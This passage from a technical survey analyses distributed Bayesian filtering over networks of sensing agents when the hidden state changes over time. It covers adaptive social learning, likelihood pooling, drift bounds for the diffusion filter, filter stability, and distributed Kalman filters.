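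**Adaptive social learning.** Bordignon and colleagues' method needs no transition rule. Before each update, the agent raises its old belief to the power 1 − δ and rescales it, which multiplies its log-odds by 1 − δ. The forgetting factor δ is between 0 and 1. In the line with δ = 0.1 and a likelihood weight of 1, the log-odds for the true state settle around 0.83/0.1 = 8.3 instead of growing without limit. After the state flips, their average crosses zero within seven steps, however long the state had been fixed before. The main version of the method also raises the likelihood to the power δ, which makes beliefs less extreme but doesn't change any decision.

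A smaller δ makes agents more accurate while the state is constant but slower to adapt when it changes. Bordignon and colleagues proved that the error probability falls exponentially as 1/δ grows. When δ is small, the time to adapt grows in proportion to 1/δ, and is about 0.69/δ steps in the two-state case.

Forgetting is a crude substitute for prediction. With δ = 0.1, forgetting lowers log-odds of 8.3 to 7.5, whereas prediction with a flip probability of 0.1 lowers them to 2.2. If the state flips with probability 0.9 at every step, prediction reverses the agent's belief, while forgetting leaves the agent favouring the same state, which is now usually wrong.

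The rule still suits problems where the state changes slowly and nobody knows its transition rule. Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed (2025), in *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments*, use it for agents that learn how to act while they estimate the state. The agents alternate one round of belief sharing with one step of learning, and the guarantee of near-optimal behaviour holds only if the state changes slowly. *Doubly Adaptive Social Learning* (2025) extends the method to agents that don't know their likelihoods. These agents' long-run error probability also goes to zero as the adaptation parameters shrink.

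**Likelihood pooling.** Bandyopadhyay and Chung (2017), in *Distributed Bayesian Filtering using Logarithmic Opinion Pool for Dynamic Sensor Networks*, have agents pool likelihoods instead of beliefs. Each agent keeps an estimate u of the group's average log-likelihood ratio and changes it at every step:

new uₖ = sum over j of a(k,j) · uⱼ + ℓₖ(new reading) − ℓₖ(previous reading)

The agent then multiplies its estimate by K and adds the result to the log-odds of its own prediction. If the likelihoods stayed constant, all the estimates would converge to the true average. But noisy readings make the likelihoods jump at every step, even when the state doesn't move.

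Suppose the agents in the line read 1, 1 and 0 at the first step. Agent 2 has not yet received its neighbours' estimates, so it counts its own reading three times and reaches log-odds of 4.16. At the second step the estimates arrive, and the formula subtracts the two surplus counts, worth 2.77. This gives the correct value, 1.39, when the state is fixed. But when the state can flip, the prediction step has already reduced 4.16 to 2.07, so subtracting 2.77 gives −0.71. Before using its new reading, agent 2 therefore assigns state 1 a probability of 0.33, while the central observer assigns it 0.74.

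Bandyopadhyay and Chung guarantee accuracy by shortening the time step, so that likelihoods change less between messages. For a fixed graph and a given error bound, the longest allowed step is inversely proportional to K^1.5, where K is the number of agents, even if the graph mixes equally fast. The longest step for 70 agents is therefore about 1/18 of the longest step for 10. Shorter steps reduce how far the state moves between readings, but they don't reduce sensor noise.

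Agents can also average their likelihoods over many rounds of messages before the next reading. With enough rounds, every agent has the joint likelihood and can match the central observer. *Likelihood consensus* applies this idea to particle filters, which represent a belief as a set of weighted samples. In a simulation that tracked several targets, *Likelihood Consensus and Its Application to Distributed Particle Filtering* (2011) reports performance close to that of centralised particle filters. The many rounds take time, so Bandyopadhyay and Chung consider such methods infeasible for fast-moving targets. In a row of ten agents, whose second eigenvalue is 0.967, the slowest disagreement takes about 69 rounds to shrink to a tenth of its size.

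### What the simulations found

Kayaalp and colleagues tested the diffusion filter on a network of ten agents, with combination weights from the Metropolis rule, which also gives the weights in the line. The second eigenvalue was 0.86. The state took two values and flipped with probability 0.1 per step. The *forgetting coefficient* κ is 0 if the next state doesn't depend on the present one, and 1 if some two states can never lead to the same next state. For two states that flip with probability α, κ = |1 − 2α|, which is 0.8 here. Kayaalp and colleagues proved that average drift stays bounded whenever κ is below 1.

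The sensor readings were Gaussian with mean 0 or 1.5 and unit variance, truncated to between −1 and 2. A single reading identifies the state about 72% of the time. With γ = K, the filter followed abrupt changes almost as well as the central observer and reacted faster than adaptive social learning with δ = 0.1. Smaller values of γ made it slower.

The authors then compared the filter with likelihood pooling in larger networks. They gave the larger networks slightly smaller second eigenvalues, which should have made the task easier:

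| agents | second eigenvalue | average drift, diffusion filter (nats) | average drift, likelihood pooling (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 5.64 |
| 30 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 8.63 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 11.88 |
| 70 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 21.29 |

Average drift equals the average of log(p/q), where p is the probability that the central observer's posterior gives the true state and q is the probability that the agent gives it. With a drift of 0.49, the agent gives the true state 61% as much probability as the central observer does, as a geometric average. With a drift of 21.29, it gives the true state less than a billionth as much.

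An agent that always reported 50% would have a drift of at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The diffusion filter's drift exceeds this with 40 agents or more, and likelihood pooling's drift exceeds it in every network. Drift can be this large even if the agents choose the correct state at least as often as a coin would, because they are sometimes very confident in the wrong state.

Drift grows with the network because of the likelihood weight. An agent that gives itself a weight of 0.2 counts its newest reading twice in a network of 10 agents and 14 times in a network of 70. Under likelihood pooling, it counts that reading 10 or 70 times. The comparison is somewhat unfair to likelihood pooling, which assumes that likelihoods change slowly and so doesn't fit sensors this noisy, but it does show that the method is unsuitable for them.

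How fast drift grows also depends on the sensors. *Hidden Markov Modeling over Graphs* (Kayaalp, Bordignon and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier version of the experiment, in which the sensor means were 1 apart instead of 1.5. The drift of the diffusion filter rose from 0.53 nats with 10 agents to 2.69 with 70.

In the ten-agent network, drift was lowest for central agents and highest for those at the edge. Across networks, average drift rose with the second eigenvalue and was zero when every agent was directly connected to every other.

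The effect of the state's speed is less simple. The drift between predictions, measured before the new readings arrive, was zero at κ = 0, rose until κ was about 0.8, and fell again as κ approached 1. At κ = 0, old evidence is useless, so every agent makes the same prediction. As the state slows, old evidence becomes useful, and differences in the agents' versions of it carry over into their predictions. When the state hardly ever changes, all the agents have time to become nearly certain of the truth, and the drift vanishes as it does for a fixed state. Only κ matters in this two-state case, so a state that flips 10% of the time and one that flips 90% of the time give the same drift.

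### Lower drift but more mistakes

Kayaalp and colleagues also compared pooling rules. Pooling before the update had the most drift. Arithmetic pooling after the update had less drift than geometric pooling, yet it led to more wrong decisions in a second experiment, which used untruncated Gaussian sensors with means of −1 and 1. They left this contrast for future work, but small examples can explain it.

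Overconfidence increases drift sharply, and arithmetic pooling gives less confident beliefs than geometric pooling. An example is the line with a likelihood weight of 3 and a state that flips with probability 0.5, where only the current readings matter. If the readings are 1, 0 and 0, the centralised posterior for state 1 is 0.2. Before pooling, agent 1's belief is 0.985 and agent 2's is 0.015. Geometric pooling moves agent 1's belief to 0.80, a drift of 0.83 nats, and arithmetic pooling moves it to 0.66, a drift of 0.45 nats. Both beliefs favour the wrong state. Averaged over all readings and all three agents, the drift is 0.13 nats for geometric pooling and 0.10 for arithmetic pooling. The two rules always choose the same states here, because the sensors are equally good and report only 0 or 1.

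When some sensors give stronger readings than others, arithmetic and geometric pooling can choose different states, as in the earlier example with beliefs of 0.95, 0.25 and 0.25. A high likelihood weight γ can also make arithmetic pooling choose the wrong state when a lower weight would not. Suppose three connected agents get readings with log-likelihood ratios of 2, −0.5 and −0.5. The total is 1, so the centralised posterior for state 1 is 0.73, and geometric pooling with γ = 3 matches it. With the same γ, the agents' beliefs are 0.998, 0.18 and 0.18, which average 0.45, so arithmetic pooling chooses state 0. With γ = 1 the average would be 0.55, and arithmetic pooling would correctly choose state 1. A probability can't go above 1, however strong the evidence, so the first agent can't outweigh the other two, and arithmetic pooling of very confident beliefs is close to a weighted vote.

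Geometric pooling has a similar advantage for fixed states. In *On the Arithmetic and Geometric Fusion of Beliefs for Distributed Inference*, Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues (2022) proved that belief in false states vanishes faster with geometric pooling than with arithmetic pooling, unless all agents observe exactly the same data. An agent that must choose a state should therefore prefer geometric pooling, but one that bets on its probabilities may do better with arithmetic pooling.

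### Error rates that never reach zero

When the state is fixed, every agent's error probability goes to zero. When the state keeps changing, even the central observer's does not. Suppose someone tells the central observer in the line, at every step, what the state was one step earlier. The odds against a flip are then 9 to 1. Three readings that all indicate a flip outweigh this, at 64 to 1, but two against one don't, at 4 to 1. The observer therefore makes a mistake in two cases:

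- The state flips and at least one sensor misses it, which has probability 0.1 × (1 − 0.512) = 0.049.
- The state doesn't flip and all three sensors are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.007.

The total is 5.6%. Earlier readings wouldn't help, because they add nothing about the present state once the previous state is known. No rule that lacks the extra information can do better than 5.6%.

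The lowest possible error rate also depends on an agent's position. With one message per step, an end agent has only its own current reading and agent 2's. Even if it knew the previous state, it would err 7.2% of the time, and an isolated agent would err 10%. Waiting doesn't remove this difference, because the state may have changed by the time agent 3's reading reaches agent 1.

For two states, Gaussian sensors and a transition rule under which the state can either stay or change at every step, Kayaalp and colleagues proved that each agent's error rate settles at a steady value. The proof treats the state and all the agents' log-odds as one Markov chain. Prediction keeps the log-odds within fixed limits (±2.20 with a flip probability of 0.1), and the noise in the next readings can then move them anywhere. The chain therefore approaches the same long-run distribution from any starting point,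 so the error rates settle even though individual beliefs keep fluctuating. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error rates.

It also doesn't imply that the agents' rates are equal, and they differ in the paper's example of three agents in a line. The sensors are Gaussian and the state flips with probability 0.5, so only current readings matter. Agent 2, in the middle, averages all three readings equally. Agent 1 gives 2/3 of the weight to its own reading and 1/3 to agent 2's, so its log-odds have the same mean as agent 2's but more noise. If each sensor is right 80% of the time, agent 2 errs 7.2% of the time, the same as the central observer, and the end agents err 12.9% of the time. If the sensors instead report only 0 or 1, an end agent's own reading always outweighs its neighbour's, so it errs 20% of the time, as often as if it had never communicated.

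In the ten-agent simulation with sensor means of −1 and 1, the error rates settled quickly and were lower for central agents. On average, the diffusion filter made fewer errors than adaptive social learning, arithmetic pooling or pooling before the update, but more than the central observer. In other models of social networks, disagreement lasts because stubborn agents never change their opinion, or because agents talk only to those who think alike. In these examples, a changing state is enough to cause lasting disagreement, even though all the agents follow the same rule and information can reach everyone.

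## Why disagreement stays bounded for a moving state, and how loose the bound is

In the diffusion filter, an agent in a sparse network makes a new error at every step, because it overcounts its own current reading and leaves out those of distant agents. When the state moves, each prediction step blurs old errors along with old evidence, which keeps the errors from accumulating until the agent's belief has little to do with the centralised posterior. Kayaalp and colleagues used this to prove that the average drift stays below a fixed bound. The bound is very loose, about 2,000 times the drift in their main simulation, and it grows without limit as the state slows down, even though the measured drift disappears.

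### How fast the state's movement erases old differences

The forgetting coefficient κ measures how much of the difference between two beliefs can survive one prediction step:

κ = the largest value, over all pairs of states r and s, of ½ · (sum over u of |T(u | r) − T(u | s)|)

The coefficient κ is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two starting states. For a two-state chain that flips with probability α, these distributions are (1 − α, α) and (α, 1 − α), so κ = |1 − 2α|, as before.

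A prediction step reduces the KL divergence between two beliefs to at most κ times its previous size, a result called the strong data-processing inequality. The two-state case shows why. A flip probability of 0.1 is equivalent to keeping the state with probability 0.8 and choosing it by a fair coin flip with probability 0.2. Every prediction is therefore 0.8 times the old belief plus 0.2 times (½, ½), and the second part is the same for every agent. The KL divergence between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the weighted average of the divergences between their parts. The shared part contributes zero, so the new divergence is at most 0.8 times the old one. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013) proves the general case by showing that, for any two beliefs, any transition rule splits in this way, with weight 1 − κ on the shared part.

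The actual reduction is often larger than the inequality guarantees. In the earlier example with a flip probability of 0.1, prediction reduced agent 1's drift after the first step from 0.35 nats to 0.08, while the inequality guarantees only a reduction to 0.28.

With many states, κ is often close to 1. If a target on a large grid moves at most one cell per step, two distant cells have no next cell in common, so κ is exactly 1, even though the target's position much later hardly depends on where it started. Boyen and Koller describe a similar problem with states made of many independent parts. One bit that flips with probability 0.1 has κ = 0.8, but ten such bits together have κ = 0.998, because "all zeros" and "all ones" rarely lead to the same next state. They proved that the rate for a single bit still applies if the approximate belief treats the bits as independent, even when the exact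 belief doesn't.

### The theorem

In the long run, the average drift of every agent in the diffusion filter is at most

2 · √K · γ · λ · C / (1 − κ)

Here K is the number of agents, γ is the likelihood weight, and λ is the larger of |1 − K/γ| and the second eigenvalue ρ₂. The constant C bounds the log-likelihoods, so |ln Lₖ(x | s)| ≤ C for every agent, reading and state. The average is over all the readings that the model can produce. The limit on the drift between predictions, before the new readings arrive, is κ times as large.

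The proof tracks the average of ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the central observer and agent k, respectively, give to the true state. This average is the drift, as in the simulations.

1. **Split the logarithm.** The central observer multiplies its prediction by every likelihood and rescales. Agent k ends up with a geometric mean of its neighbours' predictions, times their likelihoods raised to the powers γ · a(k,j), also rescaled. So ln(p/q) is the sum of a part from the predictions, a part from the current readings and a part from the two rescaling sums.
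2. **Shrink the old drift.** The part from the predictions averages to a weighted mean of the drifts between the central observer's prediction and the neighbours' predictions. By the strong data-processing inequality, this is at most κ times the same weighted mean of the previous step's drifts.
3. **Cap the miscounted readings.** The central observer counts each current reading once, and agent k counts agent j's reading γ · a(k,j) times. This part is therefore at most C · M, where M = |1 − γ · a(k,1)| + … + |1 − γ · a(k,K)| is the total miscount.
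4. **Cap the rescaling.** Replacing the geometric mean of the predictions with their ordinary average can only increase the agent's rescaling sum. Setting all the powers γ · a(k,j) to 1 then changes the logarithm of the sum by at most another C · M. The result is the probability that an observer with the averaged prediction would have given to the current readings. On average, its logarithm is no higher than that of the probability the central observer gave them, so the proof drops what remains.
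5. **Bound the miscount.** By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, M is at most √K times the square root of the sum of the squared miscounts. That square root is at most γλ, because λ is the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of A with 1/γ subtracted from every entry.
6. **Add up the errors.** Each step keeps at most κ times the old drift and adds at most 2√K · γλC. An error made n steps ago has shrunk to at most κⁿ of its size, and 1 + κ + κ² + … = 1/(1 − κ).

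The conference version of Kayaalp and colleagues' paper had K in place of √K. Boyen and Koller earlier used the same series for a single filter that simplifies its belief at every step. If each simplification adds at most ε to the drift, the average drift never exceeds ε/(1 − κ).

The proof uses each of the theorem's assumptions. Because the readings are independent given the state, the joint likelihood splits into one factor per agent. Because A is symmetric and doubly stochastic, the fifth step can express the miscount through ρ₂. The initial beliefs are positive everywhere, so the starting drift is finite and fades. The cap C limits the effect of one extreme reading, but it rules out ordinary Gaussian sensors, whose readings can be arbitrarily strong evidence, so the simulation of drift used truncated Gaussian sensors. The agents must also know the transition rule. If it depends on actions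 they can't see, the bound needs an extra term.

For two states, a shorter argument gives a bound that holds on every run, not just on average. A prediction step reduces the difference between any two log-odds to at most κ times its size. Each new set of readings then adds at most M · R to the log-odds gap, where M is the largest total miscount of any agent and R is the largest log-likelihood ratio of any reading. The gap therefore settles below M · R/(1 − κ). In the line with a flip probability of 0.1 and a likelihood weight of 3, this is 2 × 1.386/0.2 = 13.9. The drift never exceeds the log-odds gap, so it is at most 13.9 nats, while the theorem's bound is 56.

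### Connectivity, size and sensors

With γ = K, the bound is proportional to ρ₂. It is correctly zero when all agents hear each other with equal weights, and it rises as the graph becomes sparser, as the drift did in the simulations.

The bound also grows with the number of agents K, as K^1.5 when γ = K and ρ₂ stays the same. Kayaalp and colleagues describe the growth as the square root of K, which leaves out the K in the likelihood weight. They rightly add that new members don't make the existing agents worse at estimating the state. The drift grows because the central observer gains more from the new sensors than any single agent does.

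The formula also implies that γλ, the larger of |K − γ| and γρ₂, is smallest when the likelihood weight γ is K/(1 + ρ₂), which is below K. In the line this is 1.8. If the state flips with probability 0.5, so that only current readings matter, lowering the weight from 3 to 1.8 reduces the drift of the end agents from 0.19 to 0.12 nats, because it makes them less overconfident when they overcount their own readings. It raises agent 2's drift from zero to 0.03, but the average over the three agents still falls from 0.13 to 0.09.

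Improving the sensors can raise the bound even as the actual drift falls. C is 1.6 for a sensor that is right 80% of the time and 4.6 for one that is right 99% of the time. For the line, again with γ = 3 and a flip probability of 0.5, this raises the bound from 11 to 32 nats. The drift of an end agent falls from 0.19 to 0.05, because better sensors disagree less often.

### Testing the bound

In the ten-agent simulation, the lowest likelihood belongs to the smallest possible reading, −1, when the state is 1, and its logarithm is −3.67, so C = 3.67. With γ = 10, ρ₂ = 0.86 and κ = 0.8, the bound is

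2 × 3.16 × 10 × 0.86 × 3.67/0.2 ≈ 1,000 nats

The measured drift was 0.49.

A crude argument gives a tighter bound than the theorem for this network. Prediction keeps the log-odds within ±2.2, and the strongest possible reading has a log-likelihood ratio of 2.45, which the agents multiply by 10. No agent's log-odds can therefore exceed 2.2 + 24.5 = 26.7 in magnitude. The drift can't exceed 26.7 either, because no state ever gets a probability below e^−26.7. This cap doesn't depend on the graph. The theorem would give a tighter bound only if ρ₂ were below about 0.02, when the agents are almost fully connected.

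| agents | theorem (nats) | crude cap (nats) | measured drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 27 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 2,700 | 51 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 4,900 | 76 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 7,400 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 70 | 16,500 | 174 | 1.23 |

When the number of agents rises from 10 to 70, the measured drift grows by a factor of 2.5, the crude cap by 6.5, and the theorem's bound by more than 16.

Part of the excess comes from the constant C, which depends on the units of the readings even though the drift does not. If the sensors reported the same readings in thousandths of a unit, each likelihood density would be 1,000 times smaller, C would rise to 10.6, and the bound would rise to about 2,900 nats. Only ratios of likelihoods affect a belief, so the proof also works with R in place of 2C, which removes the dependence on units and lowers the bound to 333 nats.

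Two more changes tighten the bound in this simulation. All the sensors are identical and γ = K, so the overcounted and undercounted readings cancel on average in the third step of the proof, which halves the bound to 166. With two states, each prediction also multiplies the KL divergence by at most κ², rather than κ, which lowers the bound to 92. That is still nearly 190 times the measured drift and more than three times the crude cap. The remaining excess comes from treating every reading as the strongest possible one and every miscount as an error in the same direction.

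The theorem is therefore useful mainly as a proof that the drift doesn't grow forever. It also gives the right answer for a fully connected network with equal weights. For the drift between predictions, it is also right when the state's next value doesn't depend on its current one. An engineer who needs a numerical estimate of the drift would do better to simulate the network.

### From drift to total variation

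Pinsker's inequality also holds for averages, because the square root of an average is at least the average of the square roots:

average total variation ≤ √(average drift / 2)

A drift of 0.49 nats guarantees that the average total variation is at most 0.5. The theorem's bound of 1,000 nats gives a limit of 22, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1. The conversion is informative only when the bound on drift is below 2 nats, which in the ten-agent network would require ρ₂ to be below 0.002.

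The conference version uses the bound to compare the probabilities that the agent and the central observer give the true state. If the drift is at most B and ln(p/q) has variance V, then for any e > √V, with probability at least 1 − V/e², the agent gives the true state at least exp(−B − e) times the probability that the central observer gives it. This could be a useful guarantee when B = 0.49, but when B = 1,000 the factor exp(−B − e) is below 10⁻⁴³⁰.

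### Two ways to forget

The theorem relies on the movement of the state, but a filter can also forget its errors because the readings are informative. *Forgetting of the initial condition for the filter* (2007) describes both routes. When the readings carry a lot of information, two observers who start from different beliefs both follow the readings, so their starting beliefs soon stop mattering. This can happen even if the state never forgets where it began. If the readings carry little information, the state has to forget its past for the filter to forget its errors.

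In research on single agents, this is called *filter stability*. A filter is stable if the beliefs of two observers with the same model and the same readings converge, even when one starts from the wrong belief. Convergence can be measured in several ways, some stricter than others. According to *Divergence metrics in the study of Markov and hidden Markov processes* (2024), convergence in the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative error, implies convergence in the KL divergence and total variation.

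The theorem of Kayaalp and colleagues includes a single agent as a special case. With K = γ = 1 there is no miscount, so the bound is zero, and the effect of any wrong initial belief fades when κ is below 1. With κ = 0.8, at most 11% of the initial drift remains on average after ten steps.

This argument works for the KL divergence because an update on a new reading never increases it on average. Total variation can rise on average, and *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2019) gives an example. The correct belief over three states is (0.05, 0.65, 0.30), and the wrong one is (0.20, 0.65, 0.15). After one sensor reading, total variation rises from 0.15 to 0.19 on average, while the KL divergence falls from 0.139 to 0.104.

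McDonald and Yüksel use total variation, so their stability condition has to allow for updates that do harm. In the notation used here, it is

κ · (1 + κ_Q) < 1

where κ_Q is the forgetting coefficient of the sensor's table of likelihoods. It is 0 for a useless sensor and 1 if some two states never produce the same reading. A sensor that is right 80% of the time has κ_Q = 0.6, so the condition holds only for flip probabilities between 0.19 and 0.81. For a perfect sensor, the range narrows to between 0.25 and 0.75. Better sensors make the condition harder to meet, although a perfect sensor removes all disagreement in one step. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it misses the second way of forgetting.

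### Forgetting through informative readings

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, use an exact formula for what a reading does to drift. If two observers update on the same reading, then on average

drift after the update = drift before it − KL divergence between their predictions of the reading

The more the agents' beliefs differ in the readings they predict, the more the actual reading brings those beliefs together. The proof for the diffusion filter drops a similar term in its fourth step, so in that proof only the state's movement can reduce existing drift.

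Golowich and colleagues assume that the sensor is *observable*, which means that for some number g above zero, if two beliefs differ by d, the distributions of readings they imply differ by at least g · d. Both differences are sums of absolute values. The 80% sensor has g = 0.6. They proved that under this assumption, a filter that starts from a uniform belief approaches the correct belief exponentially fast, at a rate that depends on g, however the state moves and even if it doesn't move. Earlier exponential results for finite-state models without special structure had all assumed that the state mixes.

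They could not get this rate by following the average drift from step to step. To see why, suppose the state is fixed, the central observer gives state 1 a probability of 0.01, another observer gives it 0.001, and both see a reading from a sensor that is 80% accurate.

| reading | probability | drift after the reading (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.4% | 0.0036 |
| 1 | 20.6% | 0.0542 |
| average | | 0.0140 |

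The drift was 0.0141 before the reading, so the reading barely changes it on average. Usually the drift falls by three quarters, but a minority of readings raise it almost fourfold, and these account for most of the average. A proof that tracks only the average therefore gives a slow rate, where cutting the error tenfold takes about ten times as many steps. Golowich and colleagues got the exponential rate by using how much the drift varies from reading to reading.

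There are also limits on how fast a filter can forget. Golowich and colleagues show that the number of steps it needs must in general grow at least as 1/g², so halving the observability can quadruple the time. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) gives an example with two groups of n states. The state jumps at random within its group but never leaves it, so a filter has to learn the group from the readings. Half of the readings are tosses of a slightly biased coin, and the rest carry no information about the group. The coin lands heads with probability ½ + 1/(4√n) in one group and ½ − 1/(4√n) in the other. With n = 100, these are 52.5% and 47.5%. To bring the error below ε, the filter needs a number of readings proportional to n · ln(1/ε).

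The sensor in this example passes a different observability test, which measures differences by the square root of the sum of squares, and it does so equally well for every n. With sums of absolute values, g is at most 1/(4√n), which correctly shrinks as the groups grow. So a sensor that seems informative by one measure can leave two observers in disagreement for a long time.

### The gap for slowly changing states

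The bound for the diffusion filter is loosest when the measured drift between predictions is smallest. As the flip probability in the ten-agent simulation falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and 0.001, the drift goes to zero, but the bound rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and 100,000 nats. The crude cap rises only from 27 to 29 and 31 nats, since it depends on the logarithm of the flip probability.

A rough argument shows why. For a small flip probability α, the agents' log-odds settle near ln(1/α) between changes. After a change, the agents take a number of steps roughly proportional to ln(1/α) to reverse their beliefs, and the drift during that time is at most about ln(1/α) plus a constant. Changes happen on average once every 1/α steps, so the average drift they cause is at most of the order of α · (ln(1/α))², which goes to zero as α does. This is not a proof, because it leaves out the drift that unlucky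 readings can cause between changes.

Kayaalp and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't account for the quality of the readings, and they leave slowly changing states to future work. They also ask whether the KL divergence is still meaningful when beliefs in the wrong states go to zero. In the line it is, since every agent's drift goes to zero when the state is fixed.

The closest newer result, from *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification* (González, Akyıldız and colleagues, 2026), concerns a single filter with a correct sensor model but a wrong transition rule, which also makes a new error at every step. If updates don't increase the total variation on average, and prediction and update together shrink it by a factor q below 1, the long-run error is at most ε/(1 − q), where ε is the largest error one prediction can introduce. The formula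 has the same form as the earlier ones, but q includes the effect of the readings, so it can be below 1 even when κ is 1.

Extending this to a network would take more work, because González and colleagues compare two filters that update on the same reading. In a network, an agent updates on its neighbours' readings with the wrong weights, while the central observer updates on everyone's. The paper's assumption about updates may also fail. González and colleagues proved that it holds for Gaussian beliefs about a single number if the filter's predicted variance is at least as large as the correct one, but agents with a likelihood weight of K are often overconfident, so their predicted variance is too small.

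Agents can avoid the problem by exchanging many messages between readings. Kalogerias and Petropulu proved that each agent's belief then stays within a chosen distance ε of the centralised posterior, however the state moves and even if it stays still. The guarantee lasts only until a final step T that the designer fixes in advance. The number of message rounds per reading grows log-linearly with T and with the number of measurements in the network, but only logarithmically with 1/ε. Since the proof doesn't rely on forgetting, the errors from all T steps must together stay below ε.

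More messages also shrink the gap in linear systems with a continuous state. Lyu, Wen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Distributed State Estimation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems over Directed Graphs* that the steady-state gap between their distributed filter and the centralised one shrinks at least exponentially with the number of communication rounds per reading. The result requires that the agents' sensors jointly determine the state, though no single sensor has to, and that the weights of the communication graph satisfy a condition.

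## Continuous states: distributed Kalman filters and observability

Many hidden states are lists of continuous numbers, such as a ship's position and speed, so a finite table of probabilities can't cover all their possible values. But if the state moves linearly and all the noise is Gaussian, every belief is Gaussian too, and an agent only has to store a mean and a covariance matrix. A *distributed Kalman filter* is a rule that a network of agents uses to update these beliefs. The state's motion can enlarge errors at every step, so drift can grow without bound. Drift stays bounded if the agents' sensors can together observe the whole state and messages can travel between all the agents.

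### The Kalman filter in information form

The model has two equations:

next x = F · x + w

yⱼ = Hⱼ · x + vⱼ

The matrix F describes how the state x moves, and Hⱼ describes which parts of it agent j's sensor measures. The motion noise w and the sensor noise vⱼ are independent and Gaussian, with covariances Q and Rⱼ.

The Kalman filter is the Bayesian filter for this model. Battistelli, Chisci and colleagues (2015), in *Consensus-based linear and nonlinear filtering*, write it in *information form*. Instead of a mean x̂ and a covariance P, the observer stores the information matrix Ω = P⁻¹ and the vector q = P⁻¹x̂. A central observer who receives all K readings then updates by addition:

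new Ω = Ω + H₁ᵀR₁⁻¹H₁ + … + H_KᵀR_K⁻¹H_K

new q = q + H₁ᵀR₁⁻¹y₁ + … + H_KᵀR_K⁻¹y_K

Independent evidence is additive here, as it is in log-odds. Before the next reading, the prediction step turns x̂ into F x̂ and P into F P Fᵀ + Q.

Suppose the agents in the line track a single number that grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, with motion noise of variance 1, and each agent's sensor also has noise of variance 1. Prediction turns a variance V into 1.44V + 1, and the three readings then add 3 to the inverse of this predicted variance. The central observer's variance settles at 0.269, which prediction raises to 1.387 and the readings bring back down at each step. These variances don't depend on what the sensors read, so an engineer can calculate them in advance.

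### A number that one agent never sees

Now suppose that only agent 3 has a sensor. The hidden state could be one coordinate of a target whose other coordinates everyone can see. The central observer's variance settles at 0.661. If agent 1 hears from nobody, each step multiplies its variance by 1.44, and the motion noise adds 1. The multiplication alone raises the variance about 1,500-fold in 20 steps.

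For Gaussian beliefs about one number, the average drift is

½ · [ln(S/P) + V/S − 1]

where P is the variance of the centralised posterior, S is the variance that the agent states, and V is the average squared error of its estimate. The formula holds because the central observer's remaining error is uncorrelated with anything an agent could compute from the data. Agent 1 knows how uncertain it is, so S = V and the drift is ½ · ln(V/P). It rises by about ln 1.2 = 0.18 nats per step and never stops. If agent 1 kept stating the same variance while its real error grew, the drift would eventually grow by 44% per step. With two equally likely states, an agent that always reports 50% never has an average drift above ln 2, but a number that can grow without limit allows no such ceiling.

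Agent 1 needs agent 3's data, so the graph must connect them, and at least one agent's sensor must respond to the number. The general condition on the sensors is *collective observability*, which means that without noise, all the readings over several steps would determine the whole state. It doesn't require a separate sensor for every number, because successive position readings also reveal speed. No single agent has to observe everything, either. In a simulation from *Consensus-Based Distributed Filtering with Fusion Step Analysis* (Qian, Duan and colleagues, 2021), three of 20 agents measured a target's position in one direction, three measured it in the other, and 14 had no sensor for it.

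A weaker condition, *collective detectability*, is often enough. It doesn't require the agents to observe parts of the state that shrink by themselves. If a number halves at every step and the motion noise has variance 1, the error variance of an agent that never observes it settles at 1.33. *Asymptotic Boundedness of Distributed Set-Membership Filtering* (2025) relaxes the condition slightly further for agents that assume the noise stays within fixed limits and track the set of states still possible. In its example, one coordinate stays constant without noise, so an agent that never observes it still has a bounded range of possible values.

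### What the agents average

Agents can average their estimates, their new measurements or their whole beliefs. This choice determines whether one round of messages per step is enough to keep errors bounded.

*Distributed Kalman filtering for sensor networks* (Olfati-Saber, 2007) proposed three algorithms, including the Kalman consensus filter, in which each agent updates on its own readings and also moves its estimate towards its neighbours'. *Learning to Distributedly Estimate under Partially Known Dynamics* (2026) reports that this filter remains very popular because it is simple and numerically stable, although nobody has proved it optimal.

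When agents average estimates with fixed weights, a badly informed agent keeps too much of its own error. In the line with a sensor only at agent 3, agent 1 keeps two-thirds of its error in each round, and the growth of the hidden number then enlarges every agent's error. With one round per step, the errors stay bounded only if the number grows by a factor of less than about 1.18 per step, whatever weight agent 3 gives its reading. *Consensus+Innovations Distributed Kalman Filter with Optimized Gains* (2016) calls such a limit the *tracking capacity* and shows that it depends on the agents' sensors and the communication graph.

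More rounds of averaging per step raise the limit. Battilotti, Cacace and d'Angelo (2021), in *A stability with optimality analysis of consensus-based distributed filters*, multiply each agent's correction by K because averaging later divides it by K. They prove that the agents' error covariance approaches the central observer's as the number of rounds grows, even though the agents send only estimates. In the line, two rounds per step are enough to keep the errors bounded.

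Olfati-Saber's earlier paper, *Distributed Kalman Filter with Embedded Consensus Filters*, introduced the averaging of measurements. The agents average the terms HⱼᵀRⱼ⁻¹yⱼ and HⱼᵀRⱼ⁻¹Hⱼ, multiply the results by K, and add them to their own predictions. That version worked only if every sensor could observe the whole process, and the 2007 paper removed the restriction. But with one round per step, agent 1 in the line still never receives information from agent 3's sensor, so its variance grows forever. Qian and colleagues proved that with m rounds per step, the errors settle at steady values if the agents within m links of each agent can jointly observe the state. Battistelli and colleagues found that measurement averaging needed at least four rounds in a network of 100 relay agents and five sensors, and at least five in a network with ten nonlinear sensors.

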